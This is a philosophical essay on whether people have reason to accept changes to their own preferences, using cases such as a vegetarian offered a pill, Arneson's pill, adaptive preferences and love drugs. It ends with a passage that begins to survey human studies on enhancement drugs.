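Spohn's objection, which came up in Ruth's case, is that two situations can share a decision tree and still call for different choices. One of his examples is a patient who has a 50% chance of having a serious disease. The treatment works well but has unpleasant side effects in people who don't need it. In the other, a traveller knows that his train will leave at either eight or eleven tomorrow, and thinks both equally likely. The same utilities fit both:

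| | Has the disease / early train | No disease / late train |
|---|---|---|
| Have the treatment / go early | 2 | −2 |
| Do without it / go late | −10 | 2 |

The patient can take a test that costs almost nothing. It has a 25% chance of showing that he has the disease, a 25% chance of showing that he doesn't, and a 50% chance of being inconclusive. The traveller can write down both departure times or trust his memory. If he trusts it, there is a 50% chance that by morning he will have forgotten one of the times and be certain of the other. In both cases, the person can keep his present beliefs or let them change, with the same probabilities of ending up certain or unsure. But the patient should let his change by taking the test, while the traveller should keep his by writing down the times.

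A defender of decision trees has a good answer to this pair. In Spohn's tree, the person never becomes certain of something false. This is true of the test, but it wouldn't normally be true of forgetting, which has nothing to do with when the train leaves. If we correct the tree for the traveller, we get

EU(take the test) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

EU(trust memory) = 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −1

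If they keep their present beliefs, the patient's best option is to have the treatment and the traveller's is to go early, each with an expected value of 0. So the corrected trees lead to the right choices. Spohn concedes that more detailed trees might distinguish between his examples, but he expects that someone could then construct harder ones.

Spohn's second pair of cases, which involves a change in fundamental preferences, is more difficult. A man reads a travel brochure in the evening and wants to book a €3,000 holiday. He can resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go. Later, he is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell trinkets. He doesn't want any, but if he listens to the hawkers, they may talk him into buying one. Suppose that in each case he assigns a value of 1 to what he now prefers and 0 to the alternative, and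 that there is a 50% chance his preference will reverse if he leaves it open to change. The two decision trees are then the same, yet Spohn thinks the man might reasonably sleep on the holiday and refuse to listen to the hawkers.

Correcting the probabilities won't help here, because neither preference is a belief that could turn out to be false. Spohn suggests that the trees leave out whether the person regards his later position as superior or inferior for making the decision. The man trusts himself more after a night's sleep than in the first excitement of the brochure, and less when a hawker is talking to him. Spohn lets each person judge this for himself. Someone else might think he sees most clearly in his rare moments of excitement, and book the holiday at once.

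A person who judges by her present preferences can accept Spohn's suggestion, because she may now want her better-informed or calmer self to decide. Pettigrew could use the suggestion to set the weights. In either case she still has to say what makes one position better than another. She will never let anything change her mind if she counts a later position as inferior just because she would then disagree with her present self. She also can't rely on greater confidence as the sign of a better position, because the doctor could add something to the pill that makes her more confident.

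She would do better to ask how the change would come about. The pill would work whether or not the vegetarian was right about cattle, so she has no reason to trust her judgement more after taking it. Clara's case is less clear, because living with a child might teach her something about what is worth wanting, or it might just make her besotted, and she may suspect it would do both. The young nobleman expects wealth and middle age to wear his ideals away. If he thought running the estates would teach him what the peasants needed, he would have less reason to make his wife promise.

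## Whether the satisfied later self is better off

The doctor could drop the question of whose judgement to trust and tell the vegetarian that she will be better off with the pill. She might agree and still refuse it, just as a mother might give her son a kidney knowing that the operation is bad for her health. People care about things besides their own good, so they sometimes choose what is worse for them, and they can be right to do so.

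But the doctor may also be wrong about what is good for her. He has shown that after the pill she will get what she then wants. That doesn't mean she will be better off than if she had kept her original preferences.

### Two ways to satisfy a preference

The doctor's claim would follow from one popular theory of well-being. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the theory's simplest form, which is that it is good in itself for us to get what we want and bad for us to want something that doesn't happen. Most proponents add that stronger desires count for more. A preference is satisfied in this sense when the world matches it, whether or not the person knows.

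We can satisfy someone's preferences by changing what she has or by changing what she wants. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines Ann, who has a banana but would rather have an apple. We could give her an apple or make her prefer bananas. If all that matters is that she has what she prefers, either will do. Changing the preference looks much worse when a man is starving and we make him want to die instead of feeding him.

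Yet Zinke thinks changing a preference is sometimes right. If a teenager named Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, her parents should interest her in painting or perhaps punk music instead. If she later wants a honeymoon in the mountains while her fiancé wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip, they can't both be satisfied unless one of them changes their preference.

The theory also has to say which preferences count. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, Parfit imagines sympathizing with a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. If every preference counts, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. The version he calls the Success Theory counts only a person's preferences about her own life.

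On the Success Theory, the vegetarian's wish that cattle should not suffer probably has no bearing on her well-being, so she might lose it and be no worse off. Her wish not to be someone who eats them does count, because it is about her own life. The theory may therefore give the doctor a better argument about what is good for her, but it doesn't help him persuade her, since she was refusing mainly for the sake of the cattle.

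### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will make sure that you always have one to hand. The injections give you no pleasure. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and you live for another forty years. If we add up the satisfied desires, the drug is worth

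10 × 365 × 40 = 146,000

Hardly anyone believes that an addiction is the best thing that ever happened to a person, but measuring well-being by adding up satisfied desires implies this if satisfying the addiction counts for more than the rest of their life.

Parfit's solution is to count global preferences, which are about large parts of one's life or the whole of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction to one in which they were addicted and satisfied every craving. This deals with the drug as he describes it, but a different drug could also make you prefer the addicted life as a whole, just as the doctor could remove the vegetarian's second-order preferences. So we also need to know whether to count the global preferences you have before taking the drug or the ones you have after.

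Another explanation of why the drug is bad is that each injection only ends a craving the drug caused. Someone who gives you a headache and then an aspirin hasn't done you a favour. But satisfying many acquired desires also brings enjoyment. Helen, for example, would enjoy her evenings with C once she had learned to like his company. The drug is therefore good evidence that creating a desire and satisfying it need not benefit anyone, but much weaker evidence against the vegetarian's pill, which would make her enjoy her dinner.

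### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that is harder to dismiss. He is married to Sam, has friends and family he is committed to, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Taking it would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime.

One may dislike this pill only because the new life sounds poor. So suppose instead that the pill makes him want only to learn about the world, and that he spends his days reading science with great pleasure. Suppose also that Sam and the others take similar pills and don't miss him. He understands what he has given up. If we give his present life 80 units of satisfaction and the life of reading 100, he gains 20 on the simple theory.

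The simple theory treats Arneson's marriage as replaceable by anything that would satisfy him more. Zinke quotes John Rawls's complaint that people who lived by such a theory would be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" for greater overall satisfaction. People don't usually think of someone they love as a source of satisfaction that they would exchange for a better one. If Arneson would give up Sam for a journal subscription whenever that would satisfy him more, we might doubt that he loved Sam.

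This explains why Arneson would refuse the pill, but it doesn't show that the pill would be bad for him. A defender of the simple theory can accept that love involves a readiness to pass up gains to oneself, and add that people in love sometimes do. To answer this defender, we need to explain what Arneson would lose that his later pleasure in reading couldn't make up for.

If the two lives can't be compared because his attitudes in them would be so different, then nobody can say that the pill would benefit or harm him. If a friend swallowed one by accident, we would have no reason to be glad or sorry for his sake, though most people would presumably be sorry.

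### Counting only the preferences that already exist

A more direct answer is that satisfying the preferences people already have is good, but creating a new preference and satisfying it adds no value. On this view, Arneson's 100 units of pleasure in reading don't count in favour of the pill, because he would want to read only if he took it. The pill would also frustrate his present wish to share his life with Sam, so it would be bad for him even if it offered 1,000 units.

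The case for treating the two sets of preferences differently is that only one choice leaves anybody with a complaint. If Arneson refuses the pill, the enthusiast for science never exists, so no wish to read goes unsatisfied. If he takes it, the man who loved Sam had a wish that went unfulfilled. On this view, people can still be mistaken about their own good. A twenty-year-old smoker who doesn't care about his lungs is neglecting preferences he will have at sixty whether or not he smokes. Arneson isn't neglecting any, because he will have the enthusiast's preferences only if he takes the pill.

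The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a related view about prudence, or what people have reason to do in their own interest. His example is Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, or take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey agrees that she would be just as well off either way, but he thinks it would be imprudent to take the pill. He argues that her later preference for remaining a pilot can't count in favour of the pill, because she would have that preference only if she took it.

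Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, finds this odd. If Faith would do equally well in both lives, how could her own interest favour one of them? He suspects three other things affect our judgement: most of us dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and flying in space seems a greater achievement than flying a plane.

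So he replaces the pill with a little more thought. If Faith decides now, she will become an astronaut, but if she thinks for longer, she will come to prefer being a pilot. She already has all the relevant information, so she wouldn't learn anything. Dorsey seems committed to the strange advice that she should stop thinking.

In Heathwood's other example, a man called Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He prefers white, but he would prefer grey if he thought about it for longer, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. Heathwood thinks it doesn't matter whether he decides now or later. This is convincing about house paint but less so about Arneson, because Heathwood makes the example fair by removing any long-standing desire, and Arneson stands to lose a long-standing attachment.

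Heathwood's last case is more damaging. Steven is severely depressed. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life, and he doesn't now care about the climate or whether he will like it. He should clearly take the drug that makes him like the cold. But he would like the cold only if he took that drug, so under Dorsey's rule his liking it doesn't count in the drug's favour.

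One can repair the rule by letting new preferences count when they are frustrated. The warm-weather drug would then be bad for Steven, because it would create a wish that Fargo can't satisfy, while the other drug would be neutral. But suppose a woman is thinking of taking up chess, and would want to win every game but would win 60 and lose 40. If the losses count against her and the wins count for nothing, she shouldn't learn to play, however much she would love it. If the wins can cancel losses but add nothing beyond that, she has no reason either way, which still seems to give the wins too little weight.

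A compromise is to give new preferences some weight, but less than existing ones. If the weight is *w*, Arneson should take the pill for his own sake only if

100*w* > 80

So *w* would have to be above 0.8. If *w* is 0.5, the life of reading would have to offer more than 160 units. This view allows chess, and it protects a marriage against small gains but not very large ones. Those who think no amount of reading could justify Arneson giving up Sam will reject it.

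Zinke raises a further problem for any rule that favours existing preferences, including her own suggestion to satisfy the preferences people have and change them only if that is impossible. If satisfied preferences are all that is good, she can't see why existing ones should come first. The natural reasons are autonomy or being the author of one's own preferences, but these are goods other than preference satisfaction. This seems right. Anyone who thinks Arneson would lose something irreplaceable probably already believes that more matters to his life than how many of his preferences are satisfied.

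### When the standard changes with the life

So far we have assumed that we can add up the satisfaction in Arneson's two lives and compare the totals. Bykvist's work on well-being shows why this is difficult. If a person's preferences set the standard for how well her life is going, and depend on which life she leads, each life has its own standard.

Suppose the vegetarian would rate her two possible lives as follows, and that we can put the ratings on one scale:

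| | Life without meat | Life with meat |
|---|---|---|
| Rating if she refuses the pill | 7 | 1 |
| Rating if she takes it | 2 | 8 |

Refusing is better for her by 6 under the standard in the first row, while taking the pill is better by 6 under the standard in the second. Asking her won't help, because her answer will depend on which life she is leading.

We could judge every case by what the person wants now. Heathwood quotes an old definition of this kind from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, on which a person's future good is what he would now want if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of his choices. The vegetarian would then be better off refusing the pill, and Faith would be better off as an astronaut. But Steven doesn't care now about the climate or whether he will like it, so by this standard it makes no difference whether he spends the rest of his life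 enjoying the cold or hating it.

Bykvist would instead take each life's rating from the row for the preferences she has while leading it, as he did with marriage, and compare the 7 with the 8. This easily handles Steven's case. It also means that the doctor is right, by a margin of one unit, about which life is better for the vegetarian.

If we judge lives this way, however, a person can improve hers by wanting things that are easier to get. *The Desire Machine* argues that if a realistic desire is better than an ambitious one, then the best desires are those the world already satisfies, and the best life would belong to someone who wanted everything that actually happened. The paper describes a hypothetical machine that would give people such desires through minor neurosurgery. Zinke describes a similar device, which would make Ann passionately want the number of fish in the Amazon to be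 even, provided that it was.

*The Desire Machine* raises three objections to the idea that a person could refuse because the new desires wouldn't fit with the ones she has. Few adults' desires are a natural extension of what they wanted at five, and someone with no desires at all has a perfectly coherent set. A poor fit would also show only that she shouldn't enter the machine, while the paper is meant to explain why she would be worse off inside it.

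It therefore proposes that satisfying a desire benefits us more when the desire is fitting, meaning that its object is worth wanting. What is fitting can differ from one creature to another. Dog food, for example, is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. Someone who welcomed every injustice would have many satisfied desires, but satisfying them would do her little good.

We can apply this to Arneson by multiplying the satisfaction in each life by how fitting its desires are. The weights are only for illustration.

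| Life | Satisfaction | Fittingness | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, friends, philosophy, biking | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Sermons and television | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Reading science | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |

The weights explain why the original pill would be bad for him, but by the same weights he would be better off taking the pill that makes him love science. If that pill would also be a loss to him, it must be because his new interests, though worthy, aren't his own, or because what he has with Sam can't be measured against them. The vegetarian can use this theory more easily. If cruelty to cattle isn't worth enjoying, she can say that her later contentment would be worth little to her, although the doctor will dispute her premise.

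### The fox and the grapes

Even without a pill, people often change their preferences because they can't get what they want. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which are preferences formed or altered in response to limited options. The fox actually changes his mind about how the grapes taste, so a fox that stopped liking sweet things would be a closer parallel. Elster distinguished this process, which happens without the person's awareness, from a deliberate effort to want what one can have.

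Adapting may be the best thing an individual can do. Suppose a girl wants to be a doctor in a country whose medical schools admit hardly any women. Becoming one would be worth 50 to her, failing would cost her 10, and she could instead come to want a job in her uncle's shop, which would be worth 5. If her chance of becoming a doctor is *p*, then

EU(keep the ambition) = 50*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 10

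With a 2% chance, keeping the ambition is worth −8.8, so she would be better off wanting the shop. She should keep the ambition only if *p* is above 25%. If wider admissions to the schools raised her chance to 50%, the ambition would be worth 20. The government could therefore help her far more by changing admissions than she could help herself by giving up the ambition.

The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference need not be bad for the person who has it. In her view, the same preference can be objectionable from one point in a person's life and unobjectionable from another. At sixteen, the girl has reason to dread becoming a woman who no longer cares about medicine. But if she loves the shop at forty, she may have reason to be glad of it, and it would be insulting to tell her that she only thinks her life is going well.

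The opposing view starts with how she came to have the preference. She wants the shop because somebody closed the schools to her, and a theory that measures her well-being by her satisfaction may imply that this did her no harm. The theory would give the same result for anyone who had learned to want very little because they were poor, and a government could use it to justify not building schools.

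Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. We can accept that the shop is now good for the woman, and that taking it away for the sake of her old ambition would hurt her, and still think the closed schools harmed her, because she lost the chance of a life that might have been much better. If the schools opened and she applied the next morning, that would mean she had never really stopped wanting to be a doctor. If she stayed in the shop, that would be some evidence that she now cares about it for its own sake, though after twenty years she might also just be tired.

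Faith can still become an astronaut and the vegetarian can still live on lentils, so unlike the fox, they don't need to change their preferences to be satisfied.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument that there is more to a good life than satisfaction comes from Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that neuroscientists could use to give you any experience you liked. While connected, you would believe that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Many philosophers report that they wouldn't connect themselves for life, though later experiments have made the evidence less clear. If these philosophers are right to refuse, hedonism is false, because it holds that a person's well-being depends only on how pleasant her experiences are.

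Readers may be tempted to treat the doctor's pill as a small experience machine. But Nozick's machine leaves your preferences alone and deceives you about whether the world satisfies them. The pill changes your preferences and lets you see the world as it is. *The Desire Machine* contrasts the extreme versions:

| | Experience machine | Desire machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it alters | Your experiences | Your preferences |
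| Whether you know the truth about your life | No | Yes |
| Whether the world matches your preferences | Mostly not | Yes |
| Advice from hedonism | Enter | Enter |
| Advice from the preference-satisfaction theory | Stay out | Enter |

Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by seeming to write one. The preference-satisfaction theory therefore explains well why she should stay out of Nozick's experience machine, which is one of its attractions. But it doesn't explain why she should avoid the second machine, which would make her want not to have written a novel. So rejecting hedonism because of the experience machine doesn't yet give someone a reason to think the doctor's pill would be bad for her.

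People's refusal of the experience machine does show that they want to do certain things and have real friends, not just to feel as if they did. The vegetarian can similarly say that she wants there to be less cruelty, not just to stop minding it.

### When "you would be happier" is a reason

Steven has the clearest reason to listen when told he would be happier, because he would give up nothing he values by coming to like the cold, and nobody else would be affected. His case is also a problem for the view that only a person's present ranking can give him reasons, since at present he doesn't care whether he is happy in Fargo. Either he has a reason that he can't yet feel, or his depression is keeping him from wanting what he otherwise would. Heathwood blames the depression for his indifference, but what Steven would want if he were well isn't part of his present ranking.

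The doctor's promise would also be a strong reason for Riesen and for Nora, who only wanted a husband whose company she enjoyed. It would be a strong reason for Ann too, since she will never be a pop star and her dream can only make her miserable. The promise matters more when the later preference will come anyway, as with the smoker's wish at sixty for healthy lungs.

The promise is worth much less when the happiness would consist only in satisfying a want the change had created, as with Parfit's drug. For Arneson, the promise competes with his love for Sam. A gain of 20 might reasonably tempt him if he has been lonely and bored for years. Otherwise, he can admit that he would be happier reading about beetles and still not want to leave.

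Suppose the vegetarian now values her future enjoyment of beef at 1 and her part in the cattle's suffering at −6. A stronger pill that made her delight in every steak might raise the 1 to a 2, but the −6 would stay the same.

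## The ethics of altering oneself

The vegetarian might also refuse the pill because she thinks there is something wrong with altering herself this way, even if it would make her happier. She may feel that she would no longer be herself, or that her new tastes wouldn't really be hers. She may think a pill is a bad way to change one's mind, or that taking it would let somebody down.

### If everything changed overnight

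Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* (2019) describes a much larger change. You could snap your fingers and wake up tomorrow liking different food, books, colours, clothes and jokes. The author guesses that you would refuse. The reason may seem practical, since you have friends who share your tastes and have spent years learning where to find what you like. But the author guesses that you would still refuse if your friends' tastes changed with yours and you knew all about the new food and books, and asks why.

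Perhaps you would refuse to change your preferences because the person who woke up afterward wouldn't be you. Marcel Proust thought of a change in what we love as the death of an earlier self, complete once we look back with indifference on something we adored. But according to the second part of the essay, you would still be the same living animal, and could have rich memories of your old life. Other people would also treat you as the same person, so you would still owe money on your house and be married to your husband.

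If you lost your values and attachments along with your tastes, your friends might say that you were gone. Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, quotes Robert Noggle's suggestion that a radical enough change, for example from brain surgery, might destroy one self and replace it with another. But ordinary life can change a person just as much. A man of sixty may share hardly any tastes with the boy he was at ten, and nobody thinks the boy has died. So the size of the change can't be the whole objection. The vegetarian can't plausibly claim that the pill would destroy her self, since she would lose only one concern.

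The second part of the essay argues that refusing the overnight switch may simply be a mistake. If you stopped loving a certain novelist, you might drift away from the friends you made through his books. If you stopped enjoying unfamiliar food, you might travel less. So you have a reason to resist each small change. But these reasons depend on your other tastes and on how you have arranged your life, and the switch would change both. Suppose that losing any one of your ten favourite pleasures would leave you 3 units worse off, only because it would spoil something else you care about. Losing all ten needn't leave you 30 units worse off, and if losing each one would spoil only others among the ten, and the world adapted, you would be no worse off after losing them all.

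This argument works only for preferences that you want satisfied only if you still have them. Your hope that a friend's poems will find readers probably isn't like that, so it gives you a reason tonight not to become someone who finds them dull, even though you will no longer have that reason in the morning. The vegetarian's reason doesn't depend on keeping the preference either. Making the world match your new tastes would also mean changing the tastes of the friends in the story without asking them.

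### Whose preferences they are

You might accept that you would survive the switch and still feel that the new preferences wouldn't be yours. Philosophy Talk considers several explanations of what makes a preference your own. One is that you like having it, but the switch could make you like having the new ones. Another is that you have had it for years, but someone who has slept badly since childhood would happily give up her insomnia. A third is that you reasoned your way to it, but hardly anyone reasons their way to preferring pink to brown or hating olives. The last is that it reflects your core self, but the switch could change that too, and you would still need a reason not to let it. The only answer left is "because that's me", which could be a basic fact or just a bias.

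Suppose you found out that your tastes had been switched ten years ago, and that you could have the original ones back tomorrow. Many people would probably refuse. If so, they are attached to their current tastes, wherever those came from. This needn't be a bias. Parents who learned that a hospital had swapped their baby ten years ago wouldn't normally want to swap back.

The doctor could argue that the vegetarian got her concern for animals from her mother, so it is no more hers than a love of beef would be. The love of beef might even be more her own, because she would have chosen it. She can reply that what she has done with her concern matters more than where she got it. She has argued about it, read about farms, and given up the parts she couldn't defend. She would have had no chance to test her new indifference to animals in this way. This is a good answer for a value, but with a taste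 there is usually nothing to test, so a man who took a pill to like olives could reasonably call the liking his own within hours.

Authenticity can also count in favour of a change. The unwilling addict never thought of his craving as part of who he was. A man raised in a strict household who is still ashamed of dancing might feel more like himself without the shame.

### Reasons, practice and pills

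The vegetarian could come to eat beef in at least three ways. She could learn that cattle suffer less than she thought, spend a year working with farmers who love their animals and eat them, or take the pill. The first would give her a reason to change her mind and the third would bypass her judgement, but the second is harder to classify.

Callard's theory of changes like this is about people who work towards a value they don't yet fully grasp, which she calls aspiration. For example, a student might take a music class because she wants to love classical music. She senses that there is something in it but can't say what. Katsafanas (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* that the student may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. But unlike a classmate who only wants a good grade, she would reject a way of getting the grade that didn't help her appreciate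 music.

Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which someone acquires a preference in order to serve a value she already has. A woman who joins a gym hoping to learn to like exercise already knows why she wants to be healthy. The future diplomat who wanted to enjoy reading about treaties was cultivating herself too.

It is less obvious how anyone could give herself a new value. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from the values a person already has, she is only working out what she cared about all along. If it doesn't, she must have acquired it by accident or through outside influence, so the change isn't her own work.

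Callard's solution is to give authority to the later self. The music student judges her present efforts by the standards of the music lover she hopes to become, rather than judging that music lover by her present standards. She understands the music lover's standards a little better as she goes on, so her love of music needn't follow from her old values, but it won't be an accident either.

If this is right, a person's present ranking can't be the source of all her reasons. *Proleptic Reasons*, a chapter on the same theory, concludes that such a student has a reason to listen that she couldn't work out from her current desires. The doctor might then say that the vegetarian should defer to the beef-eater she would become. But she has no sense of anything good in being indifferent to cattle, and the pill wouldn't help her find any good in it.

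Callard also compares the music student with a patient, who knows that she wants to be cured and can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor. The student can't leave appreciating music to her teacher, because she is trying to learn to appreciate it herself. Pathless Path's *Are you ambitious or aspiring?* quotes Callard as writing that in a radical change of life "one's agency runs all the way through to the endpoint".

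This suggests that a pill is a reasonable way for the diplomat to change, because she already understands why she wants to. It would be a poor way for the music student, because a pill that made her ecstatic whenever an orchestra played wouldn't give her what she was looking for. A pill that sharpened her hearing might, since she would still have to listen to the music.

Katsafanas doesn't think we need a special theory for any of this. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because it got him outdoors, cleared his mind and challenged him. As he practised, running became easier, and he discovered new things to like about it, such as persisting despite the pain. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though they changed. Similarly, the student may listen because people she respects love music and she wants to know why. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, objects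 that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them.

If Katsafanas is right, a person's present wishes are enough to explain why she works towards a new value. But practice would still have an advantage over a pill, because someone who practises can stop at any time. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to end up loving opera, which she now rates at 10, or loving only being seen at the opera, which she now rates at −10. If she practises and is heading for the second outcome, she has a 60% chance of noticing and giving up without loss.

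EU(pill) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

EU(practice) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−10) = 3

So changing by practice would be worth up to 3 units of effort. But this assumes she will still dislike snobbery when she sees it coming. Like Gandhi with his series of small pills, she may lose her standards bit by bit. A young man who falls in with snobs also has a vague sense of something he can't yet appreciate, people to copy, and plenty of chances to leave.

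### What one owes to other people

Suppose someone offers Daniel a pill that would end his love for his wife, Rosa, and make him devoted to sailing. Even if Daniel promised to keep paying the mortgage and coming home for dinner, Rosa would have reason to complain, because she was also counting on his love. Daniel might say that nobody can promise to feel something, since feelings come and go by themselves. This is a fair excuse for a man whose love fades, but Daniel's would last if he didn't take the pill. Even if he can't promise to love Rosa forever, he can promise not to end his love on purpose.

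The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Callard discusses, thinks taking up a goal or a relationship is like making a promise, because it creates reasons that weren't there before. In his example, a father shouldn't have promised his son fireworks, because they are dangerous, but he may now have a duty to provide them. Callard asks what gives an earlier self the authority to bind a later one. That objection is serious if only Daniel's past self could complain, but it is weaker here because he made his commitment to Rosa, and she can hold him to it.

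Her claim has limits, though. She could release him, or decide to take a similar pill herself. People may end relationships even when it makes their partners unhappy, so Daniel can hardly have a duty to go on loving her whatever happens. But he shouldn't take the pill secretly and let her think nothing has changed.

If a pill could end love, another might restore it. In *Expanding the Romantic Circle*, Thau (2020) reports that defenders of such "love drugs" compare them to couples therapy, while critics worry that they would keep together couples who would be better off apart. If Daniel's love had faded, he might owe it to Rosa to try therapy, and perhaps a drug too if they had been happy, but he wouldn't owe this to a wife who mistreated him.

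A father who took a pill to stop loving his six-year-old daughter would wrong her, even if he kept looking after her just as well. She is too young to release him from his obligations, and he can't end the relationship as he could a marriage. A campaigner's duties depend more on who is relying on him. If he has told his colleagues that he will run next year's appeal, he should find a replacement before he takes a pill that would end his interest. A vegetarian has made no promises to cattle. If she owes them anything, it is not to harm them, and she would owe them that even if she had never cared about them.

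Unlike the other grounds for refusing, a commitment can count against a change that a person wants. If Daniel already wishes he didn't love Rosa, he may prefer to take the pill, but she can still object.

### Widening one's attractions

Some philosophers think people should try to change whom they find attractive, even though nobody promises to be attracted to strangers. Thau considers a technology that would widen a person's attractions without removing any. In a story by Ted Chiang, a device stops people from noticing differences in looks. Its users would have more potential partners and could choose between them by personality.

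One objection is that with so much choice he might never settle down. Thau replies that he could search a smaller area. If ten times as many people attracted him, and they were evenly spread, he could cut his search radius from 50 miles to about 16 and still have as many to choose from. Judged by his present ranking, he has little to lose, unless he also wants to keep enjoying beautiful faces.

Thau adds that there is a moral reason to use the technology, since it would help people whom current standards of beauty exclude. Thau notes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's suggestion that people may have a duty to do their best to change desires that prejudice has shaped.

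In *Is It Bad to Prefer Attractive Partners?*, D'Alessandro (2022) argues that preferring good-looking partners is bad even if our standards of beauty contain no racism or sexism. He calls behaviour unfair if it awards a benefit for a trait that has nothing to do with who deserves the benefit. In his view, either everyone deserves a partner or people deserve one to the extent that they would make good partners, and looks are irrelevant in both cases.

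He also thinks the preference does harm. He cites studies in which less attractive people are lonelier, more anxious around potential partners and less likely to marry. He reports that the link between looks and success with partners is about as strong as the link between sex and weight among American adults. These are correlations, so we can't infer from them how much of the loneliness would disappear if people chose differently.

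D'Alessandro argues that people can retrain their tastes, in response to the objection that they can't help whom they find attractive. A friend of his learned to like olives by eating them regularly, and the philosopher A. W. Eaton recommends looking at art and advertisements that present fat bodies as beautiful. People can also act against a taste they can't change, as many do when they turn down a doughnut.

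It is less clear that people can deserve a partner, as they might deserve a job. D'Alessandro points out that we criticise a white supremacist for caring about racial purity when he chooses a partner. But we may be criticising his contempt for other people, and a man who likes dimples needn't have contempt for anyone. D'Alessandro doesn't think that anyone has a right to a partner or that people should avoid good-looking ones, and he allows some preferences about style, because how people dress can tell us something about their personality.

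Even if the preference is bad, nobody has to take a pill to get rid of it. A man could instead give looks less weight when he decides whom to ask to dinner. Thau thinks that people have a moral reason to use the technology, but defends only their right to use it, partly because they have a strong prerogative over their own love lives. That prerogative seems to protect those who decline, too. A duty to be more open-minded is easier to defend than a duty to take the pill, since a man can try being open-minded and stop if it makes him miserable.

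### Changing because of other people's prejudice

In a prejudiced society, a technology for changing attractions could be dangerous. Thau describes how people have pressured or forced queer people into "conversion therapies". According to research that Thau cites, these don't work and can cause severe harm, including suicide. If a treatment did work, and many people used it to stop being gay, those who remained gay could become more isolated.

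A gay man who used Thau's technology would still be attracted to men, but he might then date only women because his neighbours are hostile to gay couples. Thau thinks the man would be doing nothing wrong, since individuals don't have to face severe discrimination for the sake of social progress. His decision may also be rational given his current preferences. But if he wouldn't want the change in a friendlier town, he has chosen it only as a robbery victim chooses to hand over his wallet.

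If people could change their sexual orientation, gay people could no longer defend themselves by saying that it isn't a choice. Thau thinks this defence was always unnecessarily weak. People can change their religion, and it is still wrong to discriminate against them for it, so the fact that someone could change their orientation doesn't mean that they should.

The case for a duty to change is much stronger when a preference leads someone to harm others. The contented murderer's current preferences give him no reason to take the pill that would make him a pacifist, but his potential victims can reasonably demand that he stop killing. He should take the pill if he can't stop without it, but otherwise he is allowed to keep his horrible preferences.

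### Changes that someone else makes

Suppose the doctor instead slips the pill into the vegetarian's tea. She wakes up the next day just as she would have if she had taken it willingly. If we doubt that she is still herself, or that her liking for beef is really hers, we should have the same doubts in both cases. The effect on cattle is also the same. Daniel's wife would likewise lose his love whether he took his pill or somebody drugged him, but he would have broken a promise only if he took it himself.

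The objection from autonomy is much stronger when someone else makes the change. The doctor has overruled the vegetarian on a matter that was hers to decide. Her gratitude afterwards doesn't excuse him, just as Pettigrew's love for his child didn't excuse the government that manipulated him into adopting. When she takes the pill herself, the objection applies only if somebody pressured or misled her, or if she was trying to learn something that a pill couldn't teach her.

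If she does choose freely, taking the pill may be unwise without being wrong. Thau relies on the principle that an act can't be wrong if it harms nobody. Worries about identity and authenticity may then give her reasons to refuse, but only harm to others could make it wrong to accept. Thau acknowledges that philosophers dispute the principle. A son who took a pill to stop caring about his promise to his dead mother might seem to do wrong even if he harmed nobody, although some philosophers would say he had harmed her.

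Imposed changes aren't always wrong. Parents shape their children's preferences long before the children can agree to it. A child has to acquire some preferences, and her parents can't ask her first which ones she wants. They can still do it badly, for example by making her afraid to question them.

It is harder to say what the vegetarian's friends should do after the doctor drugs her. They have an antidote, but she now enjoys eating meat and doesn't want to take it. If they slipped it into her coffee, they would be imposing a change on her too. They would have a better case for doing so if she had once asked them to, as the young nobleman asked his wife to hold him to his ideals. Their case would be weaker if they only found out about the drug ten years later, when she had built a life around her new preferences.

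## How people and language models respond to offers of change

Psychologists have asked people which of their traits they would alter, and the answers give some idea of why people refuse to change. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would take a pill that would end their concern for cattle.

### Drugs that would change the self

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve a trait if they thought it was fundamental to who they were. They were more willing to take a drug for concentration, for example, than one for social comfort. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the nineteen traits in order of how fundamental people considered them, with reflexes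 and rote memory among the least and empathy and kindness among the most. The concern people cited most often was authenticity.

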